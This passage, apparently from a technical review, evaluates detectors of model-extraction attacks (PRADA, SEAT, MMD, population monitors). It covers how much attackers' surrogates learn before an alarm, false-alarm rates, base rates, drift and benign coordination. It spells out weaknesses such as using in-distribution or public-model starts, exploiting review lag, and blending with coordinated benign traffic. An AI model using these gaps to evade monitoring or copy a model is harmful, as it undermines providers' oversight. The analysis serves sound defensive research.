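The full attack uses 102,400 queries on MNIST and 110,880 on GTSRB. "Agreement" here is a macro-averaged F-score, which falls when the surrogate misses members of a class or wrongly assigns inputs to it.

PRADA stops the T-RND attack on MNIST after about 0.13% of the attack's queries, when the surrogate already has 85% of its final agreement but only a sixth of its final targeted transfer. The alarm is therefore late if the owner is worried about a copy, but early if the concern is adversarial images. The pattern is reversed for the Color attack on GTSRB, where the surrogate has about half of its final agreement and more than 60% of its final transfer at the alarm, mostly because the attack's synthetic images improve transfer very little.

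For non-targeted transfer on GTSRB, the alarm comes too late at every threshold. A surrogate trained only on class labels, with five natural images per class (215 queries), already fooled the victim in 91% of attempts. PRADA's earliest alarm on the GTSRB model comes at query 430. An attacker who only wants a traffic sign misread, whatever the wrong label, has little reason to send the other 215 queries.

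The first two rows of the table also differ in how the attacker trains the surrogate. The Papernot and T-RND attackers each hold answers to 100 natural digits, but the Papernot surrogate reaches 40.0% agreement and the T-RND surrogate 82.9%. The Papernot attack trains for ten passes over the data at a fixed learning rate, while the T-RND attack tries out learning rates and training lengths on held-out parts of the seed set and keeps the best combination. An evaluator who used only the Papernot recipe would have underestimated capability at alarm by 43 points, making the detector look better than it was. The surrogate's architecture also matters. Juuti and colleagues found that a surrogate simpler than the victim usually lost agreement, sometimes so badly that more queries made it worse, while one at least as complex as the victim did well.

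In PRADA's defence, the surrogate may owe little of its accuracy to the victim. The attacker owned those 100 digits before the attack began, and a person can label 100 digits in a few minutes. Since the victim classifies about 98% of test digits correctly, its labels would differ from the person's on perhaps two images, and a surrogate trained on the hand-made labels would probably reach nearly the same 82.9%. The gain at alarm would then be close to zero. The evaluation has no such control, so the 82.9% could mean either that the alarm came after most of the copy was finished or that it came before the attacker had gained anything of value from the victim. The second conclusion fits digits, which anyone can label, while the first would fit a classifier of retinal scans, where the victim's labels replace a specialist's work.

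### Why a small share of the budget proves little

Detection delay as a percentage of the attack depends on how many queries the experimenter chose to run, so a delay of 0.13% does not by itself mean near-total protection. Papernot's team ran its attack for only 6,400 queries. If Juuti and colleagues had also stopped there, the same alarm would have come after about 2% of the attack, with no change in the detector or in what the attacker had obtained by then.

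Even with a well-chosen budget, the ratio flatters the detector whenever learning slows down. Suppose that the gain starts at zero and that each further answer adds no more than the one before. For an alarm after $d$ queries out of a budget of $B$, it follows that

$$\frac{G(d)}{G(B)} \ge \frac{d}{B}$$

The two sides are equal only if every answer up to $B$ adds the same gain. Otherwise the attacker has a larger share of the gain than of the queries, and the faster the curve flattens, the larger the difference.

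The type of query matters as well as the number. Juuti and colleagues trained surrogates on natural images alone, and on GTSRB an increase from 10 to 50 images per class raised agreement from 32% to about 47% with 1,720 more queries. The T-RND attack needed about 110,000 synthetic queries for nearly the same improvement, so each natural image raised agreement about as much as sixty synthetic ones. T-RND's large step size favours the transfer of adversarial examples, however, and the Color attack used its synthetic queries better. On MNIST, 50 natural images per class gave 93% agreement. An attacker with a few thousand photographs of traffic signs therefore needs far fewer queries.

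### The attacker's data and starting model

The surrogates in the PRADA study all started from random parameters. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) examined an attacker with a better starting point, a public image classifier. They reproduced the Knockoff Nets attack (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019), in which the attacker sends the victim a large collection of everyday photographs and retrains the public classifier on the answers. The photographs need not show anything the victim was built to recognise, and the attacker doesn't have to know what the victim's classes mean. The attacker does need the full list of class probabilities for each image.

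Atli and colleagues sent 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 categories, to each of five victims.

| Victim's subject | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Surrogate as share of victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 256 classes | 74.6% | 72.2% | 97% |
| Bird species, 200 classes | 77.2% | 70.9% | 91% |
| Diabetic eye disease, 5 classes | 71.1% | 53.5% | 75% |
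| Traffic signs (GTSRB), 43 classes | 98.1% | 94.8% | 97% |
| Animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 94.6% | 88.2% | 93% |

The traffic-sign row can be compared with PRADA's. With a similar number of queries, the Color attack reached 62.5% agreement and Knockoff Nets reached 94.8% accuracy, even though Knockoff Nets did not send traffic signs. The measures and victims differ, and the Color attack received only labels. Still, the gap is large enough that it is unsafe to assume an attacker who starts from a good public model needs the same query budget as one who starts from nothing.

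The poor result on eye disease is consistent with the idea that the attacker's data limited the surrogate, since ordinary photographs have little in common with retinal scans. But traffic signs don't overlap with the ImageNet categories either, so subject matter can't be the whole explanation. Atli and colleagues found that the attack was weaker when the surrogate's architecture differed from the victim's, when the service returned only the predicted class, and when the photographs were less varied. It could be stronger when the attacker had natural images from the same distribution as the victim's training data.

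Atli and colleagues built a filter that compares each incoming image with the victim's training data and with unrelated photographs, and it flagged up to 99% of the attacker's queries. Because it assesses images one at a time, it could raise an alarm at the first query, before the surrogate has learned anything. However, the attacker who needs the fewest answers is also the hardest to notice, because neither this filter nor, in the researchers' view, any other detector of the time applies when the attacker has images from the victim's own distribution.

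### Learning curves for language models

An attacker copying a language model may start with a model that already has most of the skill they want. Khilar shows how much this changes the attacker's budget. The study trained two small public models on mathematics questions with worked answers and tested them on 400 school mathematics problems.

SmolLM2-360M begins with almost no ability in mathematics. It solves 14 of the 400 problems, or 3.5%, and improves steadily with more data.

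| Queries | Gain over the starting model | Gain per 1,000 additional queries | Share of the gain at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 points | 7.5 | 47% |
| 3,000 | 10.4 points | about 1.5 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 15.9 points | about 0.8 | 100% |

Khilar calls this the *extraction* regime. The curve flattens early but keeps rising, so an alarm at any point in the range still denies the attacker some further improvement in the surrogate.

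Qwen2.5-0.5B, by contrast, solves about a third of the problems before any training. It gained 9.8 points from 100 queries, 7.5 from 300 and 8.6 from 900. These differences are within the variation between training runs. A larger model on harder problems showed the same pattern, gaining 12.0 points from 1,000 queries and 11.6 from 4,000. In Khilar's view, these models already knew the mathematics and learned only how to present an answer, so he calls this the *elicitation* regime.

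In the elicitation regime, a detector has almost no time to act. Of the detectors with a measured delay, only those that assess batches of 50 could raise an alarm before the hundredth answer. But the victim may have lost very little, because a hundred examples of a format are easy to find without attacking anybody.

Most real attackers probably want something from each regime. A company with a capable model of its own would need few answers to copy the victim's style, but many to acquire a skill its model lacks. Khilar cites a campaign reported by Anthropic of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. An attacker would be unlikely to pay for so many if the benefit ended at a hundred.

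### The gain at the first alarm

Khilar also combines the learning curve of SmolLM2-360M with the population monitor's detection times, so this is the only one of the four evaluations that directly reports the surrogate's capability when the alarm sounds. In the campaign of mathematics questions, the alarm sounds in week 1 under the weekly threshold, when the surrogate has gained 8.8 points. Under the stricter rule, which limits false alarms over the whole watch, it sounds in week 3, when the gain is 12.7 points.

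The stricter rule therefore lets the surrogate gain another 3.9 percentage points before the alarm sounds, or about 16 more problems out of 400. Whether that is a lot is debatable, since the surrogate solves only about 12% of the problems at the earlier alarm, 16% at the later one and 19% after 10,000 queries. The gain shows that the surrogate learned something from the answers, but nobody would use it for school mathematics at any of these stages, so the experiment doesn't show when a copy becomes worth having.

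The two figures are also less exact than they look. Khilar trained surrogates at 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 queries, and the alarms fall at 1,640 and 4,920. The reported gains match a straight line drawn between the measured points on a logarithmic scale of queries:

$$7.5 + (10.4 - 7.5)\,\frac{\ln(1640/1000)}{\ln(3000/1000)} \approx 8.8$$

With 400 test problems, an accuracy near 14% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and each measured gain averages only two training runs. The ranking of the two alarm rules is reliable because more answers clearly help this model, but the size of the difference between them is a rough estimate.

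A bigger reservation is that no victim model took part, because Khilar took the answers from the same public dataset as the questions. Anyone could download these pairs and train the same surrogate without sending a query, so in the formula above $Q_0$ equals $Q(n)$ and the gain from the victim is zero. The curve is a stand-in for what a surrogate would learn from a live victim. The surrogate might learn more per answer from a stronger victim, or less if the victim's explanations are too difficult for so small a model.

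The median also hides differences between monitors. All three versions have a median alarm in week 1, and so the same gain of 8.8 points, but the basic version caught this campaign in only 86% of the untouched weeks, while hollowed selection caught it in all of them. If weeks were independent, the basic version would miss the first week in 14% of runs, and the average gain at alarm would be about 9.1 points. The increase is only about 0.3 points, even though the detector is visibly weaker, because the learning curve is already much flatter by the second week.

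### When a hundredfold budget changes little

Liu and colleagues trained surrogates at three budgets for four of the attacks in the October benchmark. SeqKD trains the surrogate directly on the victim's replies. SODA starts with the SeqKD surrogate and trains it to prefer the victim's replies to its own.

| Attack | Accuracy at 100 queries | at 1,000 | at 10,000 | Similarity to the victim's replies at 100 queries | at 1,000 | at 10,000 |
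|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |

Accuracy hardly changes for SeqKD and SODA, and it falls for the other two. The most likely reason is that the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is already a trained assistant and may have been able to answer most of these questions before the attack. The benchmark doesn't include that model's score on the same tests, so the attack could have raised accuracy by a few points, left it unchanged or lowered it.

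The falls need careful reading. At 10,000 queries, nearly half of the four-word sequences in the SeqKD surrogate's replies were repeats, compared with an eighth at 100 queries, which suggests that the training went wrong. It does not follow that an attacker with 10,000 answers is less dangerous than one with 100. The better-supplied attacker can throw most of the answers away and train on the rest. Capability after $n$ answers should therefore be the best result from any training set of up to $n$ answers,

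$$C(n) = \max_{m \le n} Q(m)$$

and this can never fall as the attacker collects more. For Model Leeching, $C(10{,}000)$ is at least 61.68%, the accuracy at 100 queries, and not 56.30%. A real attacker would have to pick the best surrogate using test questions of their own, which is easy for exam questions and harder for open conversation.

In the benchmark's best detection result, MMD and SEAT flag QEDKS queries from the first batch of 50, half the smallest budget for which Liu and colleagues trained a surrogate. The QEDKS surrogate in these curves already had higher accuracy at 100 queries than at 10,000. The comparison is loose, because the detection tests used a different victim and starting model. But if the curve has the same shape there, an alarm at query 50 would not measurably lower the surrogate's accuracy, either because the attacker's model already had the skills or because the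 first few dozen answers were enough to bring them out.

### Answers after the alarm

After an alarm, the provider can close the account, but the attacker keeps the answers already sent and can combine them with answers from earlier accounts. Those answers can also become more useful over time. The same 100 digits gave 40.0% agreement under one training recipe and 82.9% under another, with no new queries, and a better public starting model could have a similar effect next year. Capability at alarm is therefore a lower bound on the capability an attacker can eventually get from those answers.

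Nor does the flow of answers stop at the alarm unless the provider has automated the response. If an alarm comes after $D$ queries, the attacker sends $r$ queries a day, and the provider takes $L$ days to act, the attacker ends up with

$$N = D + rL$$

answers. None of the four evaluations measures $L$. Khilar recommends human review of every alarm, because the monitor also flags customers who are merely testing the model, and review takes time. At 1,640 queries a week, one week of review would raise the gain from 8.8 to about 10.8 points by the same interpolation. Two weeks would raise it to 12.7, exactly what the stricter alarm rule costs. A provider who adopts the weekly rule for its speed and then takes a fortnight to read the alarm has gained nothing by it.

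For a fast attacker, the lag can matter far more than the detection delay. The campaign of 151 million exchanges peaked near 3 million a day, according to Khilar's summary of Anthropic's report. At that rate, the attacker would receive about 125,000 answers during one hour of review, more than the entire budget of any attack in the PRADA study. It then makes no practical difference whether a PRADA-like detector needs 120 queries or 5,000.

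### Plotting capability against false alarms

A provider who has to choose a threshold needs to know what each setting costs customers and what it denies the attacker. The natural way to show this is a plot with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis, its unit named, and capability at alarm on the vertical axis. Each threshold gives one point. If run $i$ of an attack raises its first alarm after $D_i$ queries at threshold $\tau$, the height of the point is

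$$K(\tau) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} C\big(\min(D_i(\tau) + rL,\; B)\big)$$

where $R$ is the number of runs and $B$ is the attacker's budget. A run without an alarm counts at the full budget. The order of operations matters: one should look up the capability for each run and then average, because a flattening curve gives too high a value when applied to the average delay. With medians the problem practically disappears, since the capability at the median delay is also the median capability.

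The published numbers supply a few such points, without any allowance for the lag.

| Detector and attack | Setting | False alarms | Capability at alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population monitor, mathematics questions | Weekly threshold | About 25% of 16-week watches | Gain of 8.8 points |
| Population monitor, mathematics questions | Limit over the whole watch | At most 1% of watches | Gain of 12.7 points |
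| PRADA, T-RND on GTSRB | 0.87 | 0.0% of chunks | No alarm; 47.6% agreement after the full attack |
| PRADA, T-RND on GTSRB | 0.94 | 0.1% of chunks, without the road-sign sequences | About 32% agreement |
| PRADA, Color on GTSRB | 0.87 | 0.0% of chunks | About 32% agreement |
| PRADA, Color on GTSRB | 0.90 | 0.6% of chunks | About 32% agreement |

For the T-RND attack, the more sensitive setting keeps the surrogate about 15 points below its final agreement. For the Color attack, moving from 0.87 to 0.90 triggers the alarm after 480 queries instead of 550. If agreement rises with the logarithm of the number of queries between the seeds and the full attack, those 70 queries add about 0.7 points, which is too little to notice. On that estimate, the 13% reduction in delay makes the change seem more worth a few false alarms than it is.

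The plot should also have a horizontal line at $Q_0$, the quality available without the victim. Each kind of attacker should have a separate curve, with at least one for an attacker who starts from nothing and one for an attacker who starts from a good public model. Drawing these curves requires surrogates trained at budgets around and below the expected delay, which the October benchmark lacks for its fastest detectors. If a curve is flat, as it nearly is for the Color attack, the provider loses almost nothing by choosing the threshold with the fewest false alarms.

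## How often do ordinary users set off the alarm?

A detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate may raise few false alarms or too many to be usable, depending on the unit. If it flags 0.1% of accounts, a provider with 100,000 honest customers wrongly suspects 100 of them. If it flags 0.1% of queries, a customer who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Juuti and colleagues report a rate of 0.1% per chunk of 50 queries for PRADA's most sensitive setting on traffic signs.

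### From chunks to customers

Suppose that each unit raises a false alarm with probability $f$ and that units are independent. A customer who produces $k$ units then has at least one false alarm with probability

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

Each simulated client in the PRADA study sent 6,000 images, or 120 chunks, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per chunk gives each client about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm. The table converts other rates the same way.

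| Detector | Rate and unit | Queries per false alarm | Chance of a false alarm within 6,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, traffic signs, threshold 0.94, without the road-sign sequences | 0.1% of chunks of 50 | 50,000 | 11% |
| PRADA, traffic signs, threshold 0.90 | 0.6% of chunks of 50 | 8,300 | 51% |
| MMD on text, June 2026 | 0.3% of windows of 1,500 | 500,000 | 1.2% |
| Any detector with a 5% threshold on small batches | 5% of batches of 50 | 1,000 | 99.8% |

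The last row is a target, not a measurement, and is roughly where the October benchmark by Liu and colleagues sets its thresholds. A 5% rate is only about eight times 0.6%, but at that rate practically every regular customer would eventually be flagged.

PRADA's chunks are not independent, because its score includes all of a client's earlier distances and so changes slowly. Once the score has fallen below the threshold, it tends to stay there for a while, so false alarms cluster in neighbouring chunks of the same client. Without the road-sign sequences, the traffic-sign model had 15 benign clients and 1,800 chunks. Since 0.1% of 1,800 is one or two chunks, one or two of the 15 clients had a false alarm, or 7 to 13%. That agrees with the 11%, but one or two clients are very little evidence.

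For population monitors, the false alarm rate is measured per week of traffic from a group of accounts. A rate of 1.9% per week means about one false alarm a year for each group. Each alarm flags several accounts, and a large provider has to watch many groups or one very large one. Khilar estimates that multi-outlier selection would flag about 160 benign accounts a week in a population of 100,000, or more than 8,000 a year if the accounts were different each week.

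### How many alarms are real

Suppose that ten of a provider's 100,000 accounts belong to attackers, and that a detector catches all ten while flagging only 0.1% of the honest accounts. The provider gets about 110 alarms, of which 100 are false, so only about 9% of the alarms are real. Because the detector already catches every attacker, only a lower false-positive rate can raise that share. The rate would have to fall to 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real.

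In general, if a share $\pi$ of the units are attacks, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, then

$$\frac{\text{real alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{d}{f}$$

An alarm multiplies the odds that an account is attacking by $d/f$. In the example this ratio is 1,000, which is excellent by most standards, but when honest accounts outnumber attackers by 10,000 to one, the detector still flags about ten honest accounts for every attacker.

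Stefan Axelsson made this argument about network intrusion detectors in 1999. In his example, a system writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches all 20 can wrongly flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms are to be real.

All the quantities in the formula need the same unit, and for model extraction the choice of unit can change the answer greatly. Suppose that the ten attackers each send 100,000 queries a week, while an honest account sends 33, the average in Khilar's campaigns. The attackers are 0.01% of the accounts but send 23% of the queries. A detector that tests each account in windows of 1,500 queries would then process about 670 attack windows and 2,200 benign ones a week, and a false-positive rate of 0.3% would produce only about seven false alarms. Base rates are therefore a small problem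 when attackers send this many queries, but a severe one when they send about as many as ordinary users.

No provider knows $\pi$, the fraction of units that are attacks, with any confidence, because measuring it would require a detector that already works. A sensible evaluation would report the share of alarms that are real for several values of $\pi$, perhaps 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

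### PRADA's simulated customers

A false-positive rate also depends on who the ordinary users are. For each of PRADA's two victim models, Juuti and colleagues simulated five clients for each of three image collections. Clients of the traffic-sign model sent German signs from the victim's own dataset, Belgian signs or images of random noise. The researchers wanted to show that PRADA doesn't depend on one kind of picture, and noise is a fair choice for that. But it is a strange way to represent customers, since nobody pays a service to classify noise and the Tramèr attack itself begins with random points.

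The choice matters because the collections gave different results. Belgian signs and noise produced distances close to a normal distribution and set off no alarms even at high thresholds, while German signs needed a lower threshold to avoid false alarms. The one or two false alarms at 0.94 therefore probably came from the five clients with German signs, which would mean that 20 to 40% of those clients had one. Their pictures most resemble the ones the service was built for. Averaging these clients with ten easier ones brings the rate down to 0.1%.

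All these clients picked their images at random. Only the clients in the driving test send images in a meaningful order, as runs of the same road sign. Images within each of the 207 sequences lie much closer together than images from different sequences, so the distances don't form a single bell curve. By PRADA's measure, they closely resemble the distances produced by an attacker's synthetic images.

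The published averages imply that, at a PRADA threshold of 0.90, the driving clients set off false alarms on roughly 2% of chunks. The overall rate at that threshold was 0.6%. Almost all of those alarms must have come from the driving clients, because the 15 other clients had a rate of 0.1% at 0.94, and raising the threshold can only add alarms. If chunks were independent, a car that sent all 207 sequences would have about a 92% chance of at least one false alarm at 0.90. The driving clients' rate must be at least as high at 0.94, though the published average for that threshold leaves them out.

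A provider serving cars would have to keep PRADA's detection threshold near 0.87, where the driving clients set off no alarms but PRADA misses the T-RND attack. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may not be reliably deployable in every scenario. The driving clients are the most realistic in the study, because only they send pictures for a reason.

### The same detectors on text

In the June 2026 re-test by Liu and colleagues, PRADA with its original rules flagged a larger share of benign text streams (51.6%) than of attack streams (49.0%). SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign accounts and 15.0% of attackers. That false-positive rate was nearly 300 times SEAT's rate on images.

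The ratio $d/f$ is 1.05 for SEAT and 0.95 for PRADA. An alarm from SEAT is therefore almost no evidence of an attack, and one from PRADA is very weak evidence against an attack. Liu and colleagues explain that similar pairs and nearest-neighbour distances behave differently among sentences than among images. The comparison puts PRADA at a disadvantage, because its inventors had written that the threshold must fit the model and its use. The re-test shows only that these detectors need recalibrating for a new kind of data, not that their statistics are useless there.

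Liu and colleagues then recalibrated the detectors on benign text and applied them to windows of 1,500 queries. They added other methods, including one based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a query lies from the centre of benign traffic, adjusted for the spread of that traffic. They summarise each method by its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of benign windows without an alarm. The last column below gives the result of the base-rate formula instead.

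| Detector | False-positive rate per window | Average detection rate per window | Balanced accuracy | Share of real alarms if one window in 1,000 contains an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 90.5% | 95.1% | 23% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 88.9% | 87.4% | 0.6% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 77.5% | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 49.3% | 71.0% | 0.7% |

Balanced accuracy gives one percentage point of false positives the same weight as one percentage point of detection, which is badly misleading when attackers are rare. Mahalanobis distance scores 16 points higher than PRADA on this measure, but an alarm from PRADA is slightly more likely to be real. Balanced accuracy also greatly understates the difference between MMD and the others.

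SEAT's false-positive rate is high partly because it raises an alarm both for windows with unusually many similar pairs and for windows with unusually few. In a separate comparison, the first alarm alone flagged 7.0% of benign windows, and the two together flagged 13.0%, as one would expect from adding a second tail. Adding the second alarm also raised the detection rate from 33.9% to 78.2%, so the ratio $d/f$ improved from 4.8 to 6.0.

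### What the MMD test's 0.3% measures

MMD's result depends heavily on its 0.3% false alarm rate. If the rate were 5%, the share of its alarms that are real would fall from the 23% in the table to below 2%. The measured rate is well below the 5% that a threshold at the 95th percentile suggests, because the test averages each window's score over 20 benign batches.

The effect of the averaging is easy to estimate. In the usual approximation for large batches, the variance of a benign score averaged over $L$ reference batches is proportional to

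$$2 + \frac{6}{L}$$

The 2 comes from random variation in what the window contains, which averaging cannot remove. The sum is 8 with one reference batch and 2.3 with 20, so the standard deviation falls to about 54% of what it was. The threshold doesn't change, so it is now almost twice as many standard deviations from an ordinary window.

The measurements fit this explanation. With a single reference batch, 5.3% of benign windows raised an alarm, close to the expected 5%. The rate was 0.3% with five batches, 1.1% with ten and 0.3% with 20. The rise at ten is probably due to chance. The low rate is real for these data, but it comes from a stricter threshold than the label "95th percentile" suggests. Another detector could also lower its rate by raising its threshold.

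The study tested 2,100 benign windows across its fourteen pairs and three random seeds, and about six raised an alarm. For each pair, all the windows come from the fifth of the normal queries that Liu and colleagues had set aside. Two random windows of $n$ queries from a pool of $N$ share about $n^2/N$ queries, so two windows of 1,500 queries from a pool of 3,000 would have about 750, or half their content, in common. Drawing more windows from the same pool gives a more precise estimate for that pool, but it doesn't show how often next month's customers would set off the alarm.

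The pool that sets the threshold and the pool that tests it are also random parts of the same collection, so if benign users ask medical questions in one, they do in the other too. Random draws break up any user's habits, so every window has nearly the same mixture of topics. The 0.3% therefore measures only how often chance pushes a window over the threshold when the traffic has not changed.

It does not protect an honest customer who develops a new interest. In the pairs that compare Wikipedia text with film reviews or news items, a customer who began sending encyclopedia articles for translation would probably look the same as the attacker. None of the benign windows includes such a customer.

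Khilar ran the same kind of test on real weeks of chatbot traffic, with thresholds set from the eight preceding weeks, and got a false alarm rate of 11.6% against a target of 1%. The two studies also differ in window size, encoder and calibration, so real traffic may not account for the whole difference. Still, the rate was far below target on resampled queries and far above it on consecutive weeks, as one would expect if traffic changed from week to week.

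### Traffic that changes

Khilar measured the effect of such change, or *drift*. Thresholds set once on early weeks raised an alarm in 12% of later benign weeks, against a target of 1%. Khilar gives two reasons for this: the later weeks contained more extreme individual users than any calibration week, and overall traffic had changed since the early weeks. Even a carefully calibrated detector could therefore raise far more false alarms than expected within months if the provider doesn't update its thresholds.

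A smaller experiment with eight test weeks and a 5% target compared three ways of keeping the detector up to date.

| Calibration | False alarms in windows of 100 accounts | False alarms in windows of 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds from early weeks only | 18.8% | 56.2% |
| Thresholds from recent weeks | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Thresholds from recent weeks, each week compared with the traffic just before it | 3.4% | 28.7% |

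Recent data solved the problem in the small windows but not in the large ones, probably because MMD's evidence grows with $\rho^2 n$ whether the unusual share $\rho$ of the window comes from an attacker or from honest users. An exam season that moves 5% of the traffic to chemistry can have the same effect on the score as an attacker with a 5% share, so a provider who enlarges the window to detect the attacker will also flag the honest users.

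Some statistics are less affected by this. In whole weekly populations, with rolling thresholds and a target false alarm rate of 1%, the two-scale score had a rate of 0.7%, compared with 2.9% for Fraudar, a method for finding groups of fraudulent reviewers, and 14.2% for a test for unusually busy accounts. The two-scale score is the ratio of two properties of the same group of accounts, so a change that affects both largely cancels out.

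The monitors that Khilar froze before the final test used thresholds set from all earlier weeks. Over 17 later weeks, their false alarm rates were 1.8 to 1.9%, and Khilar advises providers to expect about twice the rate they aim for. With a second text encoder the rates were 0 to 1.3%, so the factor of two is only a rule of thumb. All the alarms came in two or three of the 17 weeks, when roughly one window in six to nine raised an alarm.

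Constant recalibration has its own weakness, since attack queries can enter the recent traffic from which the detector learns what is normal.

### Ordinary users who act together

Drift is a change in all the traffic. A population monitor must also avoid flagging small groups of honest users who act alike, such as students with a homework deadline or company accounts that run the same script. Some group will be the most coordinated each week, even when there is no attack.

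Khilar calls the resulting obstacle the *benign-coordination barrier*. Let $\psi(G)$ be the score that the monitor gives to a group $G$, and let $A$ be the number of accounts. For a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha$ per week, the barrier is

$$B_\alpha(A) = \inf\left\{\tau : \Pr\left(\max_{G\ \text{benign}} \psi(G) \le \tau\right) \ge 1-\alpha\right\}$$

The barrier is the lowest threshold that the most distinctive benign group exceeds in at most a share $\alpha$ of weeks. With 100 benign weeks and $\alpha$ at 1%, a provider can estimate it by recording the highest group score from each week and taking the second highest of those 100 scores. An attack is visible only if its score lies above the barrier. Khilar admits that this nearly restates the definition of a threshold. The barrier is still useful because a provider can measure it from benign traffic alone, before any attack, and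 so learn which attacks the monitor cannot detect.

The barrier leads to a simple limit. Suppose that in a share $\pi_0$ of weeks some benign group behaves exactly as the attackers would. An alarm for the attackers is then also an alarm for that group, so

$$\text{detection rate} \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi_0}$$

A group of ordinary users may send queries that do not differ from those of a group of attackers. If this happens in one week out of ten and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, no test can detect more than 10% of the attacks, whatever statistic it uses. Detecting 90% would mean accepting false alarms in at least 9% of weeks.

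Such groups plausibly exist, since customers often test a language model before they buy access. Khilar simulated benign teams that sent the questions of GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, from three or ten accounts. The two-scale monitor raised an alarm in 79 to 80% of the development weeks, as often as for an extraction campaign with mathematics questions. It raised an alarm in 87 to 88% of the later, untouched weeks. Teams that sent the exam questions of MMLU set it off in only 2 to 7% of the development weeks, presumably because MMLU covers dozens of subjects rather than one narrow topic.

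Hollowed selection, the more robust version of the monitor, flagged every ten-account team in the untouched weeks but only 34% of the three-account teams. It looks for many accounts that move in the same direction, so a small company is much less likely to set off a false alarm than a larger one.

The 1.9% false-positive rate excludes these alarms because Khilar deliberately added the teams to the traffic. If a real customer ran such a test in one week out of 20 and set off the alarm 80% of the time, this alone would raise the rate by about four points, roughly tripling it. At a large provider, somebody probably runs a mathematics benchmark every week. The monitor would then either raise an alarm almost every week or, once it had learned from those weeks, also stop reacting to extraction campaigns that target mathematics.

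In a simulation with an image classifier, Khilar gave each group a concentration score, on which unrelated queries score 1. The attacks scored between 26 and 30, but tight clusters of ten benign accounts scored between 83 and 159. In a population of 100 accounts, one such cluster per window was enough to make the detectors that relied on concentration miss every attack.

The same simulation shows how a common shortcut for setting thresholds can raise the false-positive rate without anyone noticing. The shortcut builds artificial benign weeks by drawing accounts at random from the whole log, which breaks up the coordination that intact weeks preserve. Thresholds set on these artificial weeks gave false alarms 31% of the time for a test of shared direction among accounts and 100% of the time for a test of total traffic. With thresholds set on intact weeks, the whole set of tests had a false-positive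 rate of 0.6%.

More users should mean more coordinated groups and a higher threshold. If the number of groups per week follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\nu$, and their scores are independent, an attack must outscore all but a fraction of about $\alpha/\nu$ of benign groups. With $\alpha$ at 1%, that fraction is one group in 100 when $\nu$ is 1 and one in 5,000 when $\nu$ is 50. In Khilar's data, however, the threshold for the two-scale score stayed between 2.95 and 4.35, with no upward trend, as the population grew from 250 to 10,000 accounts. But Khilar assembled these populations from different weeks of the year, which removes most of the coordination within a week, so this is weak evidence that large providers would avoid a higher threshold.

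Benign coordination also changes over time. Khilar measured the strongest shared direction among accounts in real weeks and divided its strength by that found after shuffling queries between accounts. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks, barely above chance, and 2.22 in later weeks of the same chatbot log. A false-positive rate from the earlier period would have predicted the later one poorly unless the threshold had changed too.

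Khilar also tested a way to check an alarm without relying on past traffic. The provider slows down the flagged accounts in randomly chosen weeks and watches whether their work moves to other accounts. Because the weeks are random, changes in ordinary traffic can produce a misleading pattern only by chance. In 120 simulated runs without a campaign, the test gave one false positive at a 1% threshold. However, a benign team of 20 accounts with a shared work queue also moves its work when some of its accounts slow down, and the test wrongly flagged such a team in 82 to 98% of runs. The check takes twelve weeks, during which honest customers in the flagged group get worse service.

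### How much benign traffic is enough

Several of the evaluations report no false alarms at all. What this proves depends on how many independent units the researchers observed. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no alarm in $n$ independent units is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large $n$ this is close to $3/n$, so 300 quiet units support a claim of about 1%.

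On the development weeks, Khilar's hollowed selection raised no false alarms in 960 windows. If the windows were independent, the true rate would almost certainly be below 0.3%. But they came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week share many of the same users, news events and deadlines. Counting weeks instead of windows raises the upper bound to 12%. Khilar reports this larger figure, and the 1.9% rate in the later test shows that the caution was justified. To support an upper bound of 1% per week, a provider would need 299 weeks without a false alarm, or almost six years.

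| Result without a false alarm | Apparent unit and bound | More cautious unit and bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hollowed selection, development weeks | 960 windows, 0.3% | 24 weeks, 12% |
| PRADA on digits, threshold 0.96 | 1,800 chunks, 0.2% | 15 clients, 18% |
| MMD and SEAT, October 2026 benchmark | four batches, 53% | |

Even 15 may overstate the number of independent clients in PRADA's evaluation. If two clients each draw 6,000 of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set, they share about 3,600. The five driving clients all used the same 207 sequences in a different order, so they are closer to one independent client than to five.

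The October benchmark by Liu and colleagues used only four benign batches. PRADA's 25% false alarm rate is therefore a single alarm, and the 0% for MMD and SEAT is compatible with a true rate of up to 53%. A detector with a true rate of 5% would raise at least one alarm in four batches 19% of the time, so these results are not enough to conclude that PRADA is worse than the other two. The results list PRADA's 25% next to both attacks, but the second figure adds no evidence because the threshold and the benign batches are the same.

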